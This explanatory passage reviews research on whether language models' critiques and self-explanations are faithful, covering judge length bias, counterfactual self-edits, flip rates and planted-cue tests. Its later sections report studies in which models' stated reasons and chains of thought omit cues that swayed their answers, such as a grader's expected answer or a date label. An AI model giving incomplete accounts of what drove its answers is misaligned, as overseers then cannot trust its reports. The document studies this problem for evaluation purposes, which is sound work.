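When two answers differed only in the planted error, a judge chose the correct one at least 96.6% of the time, so the errors were detectable. But revisions differ in many other ways. Those made with feedback contained more changes to facts, completeness and logic, while those made without it contained more changes to tone, concision and formatting. The judge seems to have given too much weight to the changes in style.

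Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern with feedback from real conversations, where the judge chose correctly in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because a model labeled whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its labels agreed only weakly with human annotators' labels on the real conversations, though strongly on the planted errors.

Studies that rely on a model's preferences may understate what an explanation's content contributes. In Constitutional AI, for instance, critiques made no noticeable difference for large models, but another model scored the revisions. Some critiques may have led to improvements that did not raise the scores.

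### What a sound second evaluation needs

A separate judge should grade both versions of the essay to find out whether the student's rewrite is better. If its grade for the rewrite were compared with the first judge's 5, the difference could come from how strictly each judge grades rather than from any improvement. The new judge should come from a different model family and have played no part in choosing the rewrite. It should see the assignment and rubric in a fresh context, without the critique or the earlier grade.

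The judge should also not know which version is the original. If it compares the two directly, it should see them in both orders, and a preference that reverses with the order should count as a tie. For a batch of essays, the school should include some unchanged ones among the rewrites.

Even a separate judge can share the first one's weaknesses, as Zhou's panel did, so an outside check is valuable wherever one exists. For a program, the check might be a set of tests the model has not seen, and for a maths problem, the correct answer. Someone can compare the essay's figures on air quality and shop takings with their sources, and teachers can grade a sample of the essays without knowing which are rewrites.

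Regrading by a separate judge cannot show why the first judge gave a 5. The first judge has to do the regrading, again in a fresh context.

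## Why an explanation can help without being faithful

Suppose the student runs every control described so far. The essay's score stays at 5 after a placebo critique and rises to 7 after the real one, and teachers who don't know which version came first prefer the revision. The improvement is real and the content of the critique caused it, but the critique may still be wrong about why the judge gave the first draft a 5.

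### Instructions and reports

During the rewrite, the model treats "The essay lacks evidence" as an instruction and adds evidence where it would fit. Writing a good instruction like this takes knowledge of essays but not of how the judge arrived at 5, so a teacher who had never seen the grade could write the same comment.

Reporting the reason for the grade is harder, because the model would need to know what had influenced the judge. A language model has learned from a vast amount of writing about essays, where complaints about thin evidence are common. It could produce this critique from that knowledge alone, whether the judge had responded to the evidence, the length or the tone. Reading the critique more closely would not show which, because the words would be the same in each case.

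*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a similar division in research on faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it shows what drove the output, and causal faithfulness if the output depends on it. In the loop, the rewrite can depend heavily on a critique that shows nothing about what drove the first grade.

An instruction can help even when it is false. Melcer and colleagues' model scored higher when its prompt falsely claimed that every puzzle had a definite answer.

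### What changing the critique can't reveal

Call whatever led the judge to give a 5 the hidden cause. With an arrow for "influences", the question involves three causal paths:

- hidden cause → s0
- e → y1 → s1
- hidden cause → e

The hidden cause influenced s0 by definition. Experiments with placebos and swapped critiques test whether e influenced y1 and s1, but not whether the hidden cause influenced e. Changing a critique after the model has written it cannot show why the model wrote it. Similarly, a newspaper that printed a false weather forecast might learn how many readers carry umbrellas because of forecasts, but not how the forecaster works.

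A critique can also match the hidden cause of a grade by coincidence. A model that tells every student to add evidence will be right about the reason for the grade whenever the problem was too little evidence, but nobody could rely on its explanation for the next essay.

When a language model judges texts, its explanation sometimes omits a factor that influenced its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They labelled one text as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. For creative writing, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's rate of choosing the first text by 71 percentage points, yet none of its reasons mentioned the dates. Some models mentioned the dates more often when judging factual answers, with Qwen3-235B doing so in 57% of its reasons. A reason that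 leaves out the date might still be good advice for improving the losing story.

### An essay that improves for another reason

The table uses invented numbers to show how a judge that responds only to length would grade four versions of the student's essay. The first draft has 300 words and no evidence.

| | 300 words | 450 words |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | 5 | 7 |
| With evidence | 5 | 7 |

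If the student adds evidence but cuts other material to keep the essay at 300 words, the grade stays at 5. Adding 150 words without evidence raises it to 7, and adding 150 words with evidence also gives 7. The extra length therefore adds 2 points whether or not the essay includes evidence, and evidence adds none at either length.

The student sees only two of these versions, the short draft without evidence and the long rewrite with it. A judge that responded only to evidence would give 5 to both versions without evidence and 7 to both versions with it. The student's two essays would still get 5 and 7, so the student can't tell from the grades whether the judge rewards evidence or length.

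The advice to add evidence raises the grade because following it makes the essay longer. A placebo critique that did not lead the model to write more would leave the grade at 5, so an experiment would correctly find that the critique's content has an effect. The teachers may prefer the new essay because they care about evidence, even though evidence doesn't affect the judge's grade. The critique is then true of the essay and useful to the student, but it is not the real reason for the judge's grade.

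Similarly, the mechanic from earlier might blame dirt on the battery terminals when a car won't start. Cleaning the terminals involves taking off a cable and tightening it again. If the real problem was a loose cable, the car will start and people will wrongly conclude that dirt was the cause.

Real judges are less extreme than the one in the table, but some favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. A judge's bias score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

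| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 |

With these judges, the same critique could lead to the same rise in grade for different reasons. Padding alone might raise Llama's grade, while Claude Sonnet 4 would be slightly more likely to mark it down. All five judges also responded to content, choosing a complete answer over a shortened copy of it in 88% to 100% of 25 pairs. But those pairs differ in both length and content, like the student's two essays. Separating the two effects would require answers of equal length with different amounts of content.

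Comparing the lengths and grades of existing essays is not a good substitute, because the student's judge could give long essays high grades without grading length. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of two models answer 24 examination questions and grade all the answers against the official marking standards. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. Yet Lin's comparison across the six writers showed no reward for length itself. Perhaps the better answers were longer because they covered more points.

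### Faithful explanations that don't help

A faithful explanation of the grade can also be useless to the student. Suppose the judge gave the essay a 5 because it argues for closing the city centre to cars, a position the judge marks down. A critique that gives this reason is faithful, but the assignment was to argue for the closure, so the student can't act on the critique without failing the assignment. The same critique would be very useful to a school deciding whether to use the judge.

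The same problem arose in the refused housing applications that Arunkumar V studied. A family could be given a true reason for its refusal, address it, and still be refused on another ground. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a faithful explanation may be too technical for its reader or unrelated to the reader's task. They want developers to evaluate both whether an explanation is faithful and whether people can act on it, since neither guarantees the other.

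Earlier research on image classifiers also showed a gap between faithfulness and usefulness. Colin, Fel and colleagues point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) that a list of every parameter in a classifier would be entirely faithful, but nobody could understand it. They tested six methods that produce heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the classifier's decision. Their 1,150 participants studied images with the classifier's answers, and some also saw heatmaps. All then had to predict the classifier's answers on new images without heatmaps.

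A heatmap was useful here if it taught people to predict the classifier, whereas a critique in the loop is useful if it leads to a better text. Predicting a classifier seems much closer to understanding it, so one might expect faithfulness to matter more for heatmaps.

The heatmaps helped in two of the three scenarios. In one, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The best heatmaps, from a method called Grad-CAM, made participants about a third more accurate than people who saw none. In the other, a task with two families of leaves, the best methods raised accuracy by about 13%. No method helped significantly in the third scenario, where the classifier often failed to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes.

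Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness. This measure is how far the classifier's score falls when the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important are removed. Faithfulness did not predict usefulness. In the two scenarios where heatmaps helped, some of the least useful methods had among the best faithfulness scores. The comparison covers only six methods, and the faithfulness measure has critics, so the result is weak evidence that faithfulness makes heatmaps less useful. It is better evidence that a high score on this measure is not enough to make a heatmap useful.

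One reason may be that a heatmap can correctly show that the classifier relied on the fox's ears without showing whether their shape, colour or size mattered. If both kinds of fox have similar ears, a person who knows where to look still can't predict the classifier's answer.

### How much a better grade should change one's mind

There is a reasonable case for inferring faithfulness from usefulness. The same judge grades the original essay and the rewrite, presumably by similar standards. If its critique identifies what lowered the first grade, fixing that should raise the second. If the critiques didn't reflect those standards, they would be guesses, and some of the rewrites based on them should fail to improve the grade. Explanations that consistently lead to higher grades therefore seem likely to be at least partly accurate about the judge's standards.

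Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, provides the best support for this view. Li generated artificial credit scores with a known formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

GPT-4o then predicted scores with explanations of varying accuracy in its prompt. Li made the less accurate ones by randomly changing the importance of each feature. The table shows the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a mistake and gives extra weight to large ones.

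| Explanation in the prompt | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 5.97 |
| With 10% noise | 3.36 |
| With 5% noise | 1.84 |
| With 1% noise | 0.98 |
| Exact | 0.81 |

More accurate explanations led to better predictions throughout. But even the least accurate one reduced the error by 44%, so a researcher couldn't tell how accurate an explanation was just from the fact that it helped. They would also have to know how much help to expect at each level of accuracy.

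Li also proves a general result. Let d be the distance between an explanation and the truth, and let B be the largest possible loss on one prediction. Under Li's conditions, a model that follows the explanation has at most this much more expected loss than the best available model:

extra loss ≤ 2B × √(φ(d) / 2)

Here φ is a function that starts at zero and rises with d, so the extra loss must shrink to zero as an explanation approaches the truth. But the student needs to infer accuracy from usefulness, and an upper limit on loss doesn't support that inference, because an inaccurate explanation could still do well. Li rules this out by assuming that the extra loss is at least some amount that rises with d, so a badly inaccurate explanation cannot lead to a nearly optimal model. The same assumption about the essay judge would fail in the invented table, where a false account of the judge's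 reason leads to the highest grade.

Li calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the true relationships in the data, such as the credit formula, but the student wants to know what influenced a particular judge. In Li's example, several models learned to predict the credit scores with low error, but according to a standard attribution method, they relied on the features to different degrees. One neural network relied more on delinquencies than on utilisation, although utilisation matters slightly more in the formula. A correct explanation of credit scores could therefore misdescribe the network that predicts them.

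Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much the student should learn from the better grade. The following probabilities are invented. Suppose the student thinks there is a 50% chance that the critique is faithful. A starting point near zero would be too pessimistic, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting the explaining model's behaviour. Suppose also that the grade rises 70% of the time after a faithful critique, and 65% of the time after one that is merely competent, meaning that it gives sensible advice but misstates the judge's reason. After seeing the grade rise, the student should believe that the critique is faithful with probability:

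(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.65) ≈ 0.52

The better grade has raised the probability from 50% to 52%. If the grade had not risen, the probability would have fallen only to 46%. More essays would help, but by the usual statistical standards it would take about 700 to tell a success rate of 70% from one of 65%, and the researcher would need to know both rates in advance.

A more specific prediction can do much better. If the judge really responded to missing evidence, adding evidence without adding words should raise the grade. Suppose this happens 70% of the time when the critique is faithful and 20% of the time when it is merely competent. If the grade rises, the probability becomes:

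(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.78

If the grade doesn't rise, the probability falls to 27%. The grade rises equally often after a faithful critique in both examples. The second test is more informative because a false explanation is much less likely to pass it.

Unusual advice can also be informative about whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a judge criticizes an essay for opening with a question, and deleting the question raises that judge's grade but no other judge's. Almost any adviser might have suggested more evidence, but a competent adviser who knew nothing about this judge would probably not have picked out the opening question.

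### Selecting explanations by measured faithfulness

If faithful explanations were generally more useful, selecting for faithfulness should improve results. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B) on six task sets: commonsense questions (ECQA), whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), sarcasm (SNARKS), logical expressions, judgements about causes, and school maths (GSM8K).

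Each prompt in the experiment contained six worked examples (few-shot examples) followed by a new question. Every example had a question, its correct answer and, in most conditions, an explanation. The model could learn from the explanations how to approach a kind of problem, but they contained no feedback on its answer to the new question, so the experiment did not use the loop of critique and rewriting.

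Dhaini and colleagues chose examples from questions that the model had previously got wrong, so its original explanations supported wrong answers. To make its explanations comparable with those from other sources, they gave the model the correct answers and had it write new explanations. The new explanations cannot show why the model gave its original answers, because they justify different ones.

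The new explanations were nevertheless more useful than the originals, by an average of 4.7 percentage points when the researchers selected examples at random. They were 17.7 points better on logical expressions but 3.5 points worse on ECQA. Knowing the right answer seems to have mattered more than staying close to what the model had first produced.

Explanations from outside models are further evidence that an explanation can help without being faithful. Average accuracy was 68.6% with examples that had no explanations, 70.6% with randomly selected self-explanations, 77.0% with explanations by GPT-4o mini, and 75.6% with explanations by o3-mini. Outside teachers also beat self-feedback in the experiments by Cupiał and colleagues. An outside model has no access to the tested model's processing, so its explanations can only be supplying knowledge of the task.

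Dhaini and colleagues used two automatic measures of faithfulness. The edit test has the model change its explanation to support another answer, then answer the question again with the edited explanation in the prompt. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. The composite score averages three parts:

- whether the explanation can answer questions that the model generated from it
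- whether the model changes its answer when the explanation supports a different one
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information after important words disappear

The researchers then built prompts from the six examples whose self-explanations scored highest or lowest. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with random selection.

| Self-explanations in the prompt | All six task sets | Without GSM8K |
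|---|---|---|
| Most faithful by the composite score | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Most faithful by the edit test | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Least faithful by the composite score | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Least faithful by the edit test | −4.1 | +2.8 |

A few extreme results produced much of the apparent modest support for faithfulness in the first column. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 55.2% to over 90% with the most faithful explanations by either measure, while Mistral 7B fell from 48.7% to 8.2% with the explanations the edit test rated most faithful. On ECQA, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 78.0% to 23.0% with the explanations that had the lowest composite scores, which accounts for about two-thirds of the average loss in that row. Without GSM8K, the explanations the edit test rated least faithful gave the best results in the table.

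Selecting explanations also changes which questions appear in the prompt. Dhaini and colleagues checked for this on the five task sets other than GSM8K by running the same examples without explanations. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 0.4 points when they were selected as most faithful by the composite score, by 2.0 points when selected as most faithful by the edit test, and by 3.0 points when selected at random. On these tasks, explanations with high faithfulness scores showed no sign of being more useful than random ones.

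The content of the explanations did matter. The researchers kept the examples with the highest composite scores but paired each question with a self-explanation written for another question in the same set. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points on average, although it rose by 6.3 on SNARKS. On the five sets other than GSM8K, accuracy was 70.6% with matching explanations, about 66.5% with swapped ones and 70.2% with none. Swapping therefore lowered accuracy mainly because the wrong explanations hurt, rather than because the right ones had helped. In a harsher test, which used outside models' explanations from an entirely different task, accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

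The two measures of faithfulness disagreed on 50.4% of explanations, about as often as two coin tosses would. Some of this disagreement may come from turning the composite score into a yes or no. Dhaini and colleagues counted an explanation as faithful if its score was at or above the 75th percentile for that model and task, while the edit test had no cut-off. Even so, a researcher who used only one measure could have reached different conclusions about which explanations were faithful and whether they helped, depending on the measure.

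Both measures also depend heavily on whether the model follows an explanation placed in its prompt. A model that followed every explanation would always pass the edit test, even if the explanation had nothing to do with its first answer. The measures therefore test explanations more as instructions than as reports, and the small effects in the table don't show how useful faithful explanations would be. A test of a stated reason has to change the input that the reason refers to. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does this by checking whether a model's own suggested edits change its prediction.

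## Testing a stated reason by rewriting the input

Suppose the judge can only pass or fail the student's essay, and fails it. The student asks for the smallest change that would make the essay pass. The judge adds two figures on air quality and changes nothing else. The student then submits the edited essay in a new conversation, where the judge can see neither its earlier decision nor its own edit. If the judge now passes the essay, the edit has flipped the decision.

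Researchers call the edited essay a self-generated counterfactual because the judge wrote the change that was supposed to alter its decision. "With these two figures, I would have passed the essay" is a prediction about this judge, whereas "Add evidence" is advice any teacher could give. If the judge fails the edited essay, the prediction was false, even if the essay is now much better. The prediction can also be true when the edit doesn't improve the essay, such as deleting an opening question that only this judge dislikes.

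### Flip rate and edit size

Researchers usually report two measures:

flip rate = edits that change the model's decision / all edits tested

edit size = edit distance / length of the longer text

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the edited one.

A flip rate means little unless the size of the edits is also known. A judge could replace a failing essay with an excellent new one and pass it. The decision would flip, but the student would learn only that the judge passes excellent essays. The same problem can occur with a short text. In a sample prompt from *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, a review calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging, and the edited version calls it engaging, enjoyable and surprising. The model's answer changes from negative to positive, but nobody can tell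 whether changing one of those words would have been enough.

A small edit leaves fewer possible explanations for the flip, but it can still greatly change the meaning of the text. Adding "not" to a sentence, for example, may reverse its meaning.

### The first self-consistency tests

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) introduced this kind of test for language models' explanations of themselves. In the paper's example, Llama 2 rejects a candidate for a senior software job. When asked to change at most five words of the résumé so that it would accept the candidate, the model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. It accepts the edited résumé in a new session, so the explanation passes what the paper calls a self-consistency check.

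They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on film reviews, two sets of questions about short stories, and pairs of texts where the task was to judge whether one followed from the other. They kept only texts that the model had classified correctly. Otherwise, if a model had mistaken a positive review for a negative one and was then asked to make it negative, it could pass the check without changing a word.

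Llama 2 and Mistral flipped their answers consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon never did well. Madsen and colleagues also had the models list the words they needed for a classification, then hid those words, which should have left the model unable to answer if the list was right. The largest Llama 2 model did well on this test with one set of story questions and the pairs of texts, but not with film reviews, where its edits had worked. So a model's success with one kind of explanation was a poor guide to its success with another.

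A failed check does not prove that the model can't explain itself, because a different prompt might have worked. A successful check does not prove that it can, as Madsen and colleagues point out, because a model with no knowledge of itself could pass by imitating people well both when it classifies and when it edits. Film reviews may have been the easiest case because nearly everyone knows which words make a review positive.

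### When the earlier answer stays in the conversation

Asking the edited question in a new conversation changes the results a great deal. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six sets of tasks. Each model answered a question, edited it to produce a specified different answer, and then answered the edited question. They ran the last step both in a new conversation and with the earlier steps still in view. The table shows how often the model gave the answer its edit was meant to produce.

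| Model | Task | New conversation | Earlier steps in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | School maths | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 27B | School maths | 6% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | School maths | 13% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Decisions about people, such as loans | 90% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Film reviews | 92% | 54% |

A researcher who left the earlier steps in view would conclude that Mistral's maths edits nearly always worked, when none of them did. The conversation already contained the target number, so the model could repeat it without solving the edited problem. The reason the earlier steps sometimes lowered the rate is less clear, but some models may have stuck to their first answer.

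In one of the maths problems, a box of sweets and brownies starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles, which gives 16. A Llama model was asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it raised the starting weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the changed problem is 22, but the model answered 26 when given it in a new conversation.

However, the low maths scores are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because writing a problem with a given answer is hard in itself. In this case, the final step doubles the result, which makes any whole number even, so reaching 25 requires a fraction or a change to that step. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked for answers without working, which probably led to more arithmetic mistakes.

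The other tasks show why both measures are necessary. Gemma 2 27B flipped 99% of its answers on film reviews and 100% of its income predictions. But its successful edits to the reviews averaged 72% in size, compared with 14% for the income descriptions. The reviews were single sentences, so a few new words counted as a large edit, but changes on that scale still reveal little about what the model had relied on.

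### Asking for the smallest change

In ordinary text, nobody knows the smallest edit that would have changed the model's answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using questions with only two to four features. One task was to predict whether someone in the United States earned more than $50,000, given only their age and education. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there were 1,920 possible people. The researchers asked the model about all of them, so for any person they could find the most similar one who received a different answer.

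They measured distance by taking the change in each feature as a share of its range and averaging across the features. The overshoot is how much further an edit went than it needed to:

overshoot = distance to the model's edit − distance to the nearest successful edit

Seven models wrote edits in response to two requests, a plain one for a change that would flip the decision and one for the smallest such change. The table shows results for OpenAI's o3.

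| Task | Overshoot, plain request | Nearest edit found, plain request | Overshoot, smallest change | Nearest edit found, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 4.3% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

With the plain request, all of o3's edits flipped its decision, but many changed the input far more than necessary. When asked to turn a house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 set the area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to their maximums in 46% of cases. That edit would flip the decision of almost any model that values bigger houses more highly, so its success is little evidence that o3 could identify its own threshold.

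When o3 had to make the smallest change, only about 40% of its edits worked. The overshoot figures in the table cover only the edits that worked, many of which probably started close to the threshold. Across all seven models, the average flip rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the decisions were too unstable to predict. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every wording. Calculating distance was not the main obstacle either, at least for reasoning models, which picked the nearest of four options at least 98% of the time.

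The models may not have tried to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning about house prices, the researchers found no explicit attempt at self-prediction, and the model often wrote as if another system made the decisions. When they told it to predict its own answer for each candidate edit, its flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

"Don't know their own decision boundaries" is a fair description of these results, but not knowing a boundary is a narrower failing than not knowing one's reasons. A model might correctly report that education mattered most and still misjudge by one level how much more education would have changed its answer. The researchers did not measure how close the failed edits came. A near miss could still be informative to a student asking why an essay failed.

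### Naming the reasons before editing

A more direct way to test a stated reason is to have the model name what drove its decision, then change only that. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* compares this with a plain request for a minimal edit. In the guided version, the model lists the words it says caused its answer, then edits only words from that list. The study tests ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI.

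Model size made the biggest difference. Averaged across prompting methods, Llama's flip rate on film reviews rose from 4% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on all six sets of tasks, but their results for Gemma and Mistral were mixed.

The researchers write at one point that naming the words first lowers the flip rate, but their detailed results are more even. The guided version did better in 11 of 20 settings and worse in 9, with averages of about 63% and 62%. It did worse in all six settings with Qwen models of at least 14 billion parameters. The largest Qwen model flipped 94% of film reviews with free editing and 83% when it could change only the words it had named. When a guided edit failed to flip a review, the list may have left out something that mattered, or the edit may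 have been too small.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that naming the reasons first had mixed effects. It raised Gemma 2 27B's flip rate from 23% to 72% on judging how two sentences were related, but lowered it from 100% to 46% on predicting incomes.

In 15 of the 20 settings in the Llama and Qwen study, the guided version had the highest share of edits on words that people had marked as evidence. That makes the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. The plain and guided prompts also asked for an edit that would change the answer of "the classifier" without telling the model that it was the classifier, so a model could do well by knowing how classifiers generally behave.

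To find out whether the named words were special, the researchers would need to compare them with other words from the same text.

### Repeating the edit until it works

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind using a system called iFlip. A language model edits a text to change a classifier's answer. If the answer stays the same, the language model receives feedback and tries again, for up to five rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of words that influenced the classifier, or the language model's written comments on its own edit.

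iFlip shows how much repeated attempts can achieve and how much the feedback matters. It does not test whether a model can explain its own decisions, because the classifier is BERT, a separate and much smaller model. The table gives flip rates for edits by OLMo 2 7B. In SNLI, the classifier judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, and OLMo edited one of the two. SHAP estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's answer.

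| Feedback | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI, first sentence | SNLI, second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Random words | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| Least important words (SHAP) | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.2 | 78.0 |
| Most important words (SHAP) | 96.8 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
| Classifier's confidence | 96.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 82.6 |
| Written comments | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |

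Across four methods of ranking words, the most important words raised the flip rate by only about 1% over the least important, but with 11% fewer edits. With SHAP, the least important words did slightly better than the most important ones in three of four comparisons. When the model edited SNLI's first sentence, random words produced the highest flip rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the language model often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing the listed words. If so, the flips are poor evidence that those words mattered.

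If a model uses the same loop to flip its own decisions, retrying until it succeeds, the extra attempts would raise the final flip rate even if the model had no information about how it makes those decisions. The success rate on the first attempt, before the model gets any feedback on its edit, is a better measure of how much of this information it had.

An edit found by trying many versions of the input can still reveal something true about the classifier, even if the classifier could never have predicted that the edit would work. But some answers may flip by chance, especially if they vary from one run to the next, so the researcher should test the successful edit again in several new conversations.

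It also helps to try the edit on a different model, because an edit that changes one model's answer but not others' is better evidence of knowledge about that model. When Wang and colleagues gave film reviews edited for BERT to another classifier, RoBERTa, OLMo's edits with written comments still changed the answer 93% of the time. Those edits mostly relied on what makes any review sound positive or negative. On news topics, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from between 73% and 80% on BERT to a little over 50% on RoBERTa, so more of the edits depended on the particular classifier.

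### Side effects of an edit

If adding evidence also makes the essay longer, the student can't tell from a successful edit which change mattered to the judge.

Almost any change of wording can also alter a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first result is not clear evidence of gender bias.

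They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. With this control, most of the effects of gender and writing style in an earlier medical study disappeared, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. But they still found clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from biographies. For the essay, the equivalent control would be to regrade the failed draft after a few trivial changes.

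A paraphrase controls for general sensitivity, but not for a particular side effect such as correcting typos. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) address this problem by comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, rather than with the original text. They studied reward models, which score responses and help train language models, but the method could apply to any judge that gives a numerical grade.

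Let R(y) be the score of text y. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite that gives the text some feature, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that removes it. If the original has the feature, the estimated effect is:

effect = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

If the original lacks the feature, it is:

effect = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The rewriting model produces both texts in each comparison, so its habits, such as tidying the prose, should affect both. The estimate is an average over many texts.

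Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" and corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. It then rewrote that version to start with "It" again, and the score stayed at −5.6.

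Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Across all the reviews, the error from comparing originals with first rewrites grew as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

RATE assumes that the side effects don't depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and that their effect on the score is simply added to the feature's own effect. Correcting typos probably satisfies the first assumption, but changing the length of the student's essay would not. A model that adds 150 words along with the evidence may cut 150 words when it removes the evidence, so the two rewrites would still differ in length. The student would have to hold the length fixed in both.

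Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses had suggested. They conclude that some reported bias towards length may come from how researchers measured it.

### How much a flip can explain

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a user who asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum`, whose two parameters were named `max` and `min`. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses, usually as 2 to 9. After an automated investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

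The new names left the calculation unchanged, and with 30 responses to each version, luck is an unlikely explanation. Among the other names the investigator tried, "upper" and "lower", which suggest a range, led to the error, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. These edits are strong evidence that Gemma relied too much on the names, but they do not show how it processed the names internally. Karvonen and colleagues limit their explanations to claims about behaviour.

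Another model found this explanation, so it could be true without Gemma having any self-knowledge. The researchers also trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. Karvonen and colleagues do not take this improvement as evidence of introspection, because a model can learn such patterns from the results of past experiments.

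Even if changing only the stated reason reverses a decision, that reason may be only part of the explanation. If replacing the biology degree makes Llama 2 accept the candidate, the rejection depended on the degree. But adding a programming job might also have changed the outcome, and Llama 2 might reject other biologists for reasons unrelated to their degrees. Someone who wants to know how the model treats biology graduates would have to make the same edit to many résumés.

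## Testing whether explanations report what drove the answer

Researchers can test an explanation without having the model rewrite its output. They can plant a cause in the prompt and see whether the explanation mentions it, test whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other decisions, or intervene on the model's internal computation.

### Planted cues

A planted cue is a hint that the experimenter adds to the prompt to measure its effect. A researcher might add a line saying that the student wrote the essay in ten minutes, then have the judge grade it several times with the line and several times without. If the grades average 5 with the line and 7 without it, the line lowered the grade. If the judge's critique mentions only the essay's lack of evidence, it leaves out something that influenced the judge.

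Miles Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test on chain of thought in 2023. As Parcalabescu and Frank describe it, the cues included a suggested answer and worked examples in which the answer was always A. The models' written reasoning could hide how much these cues affected their answers.

Reasoning models write far more before they answer, so they have more chances to mention a cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues that pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a cue as influential if the model switched to that answer. Models switched 10,276 times with the five cues that added text to the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the cue.

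| Cue | Influenced answers | Share that acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |
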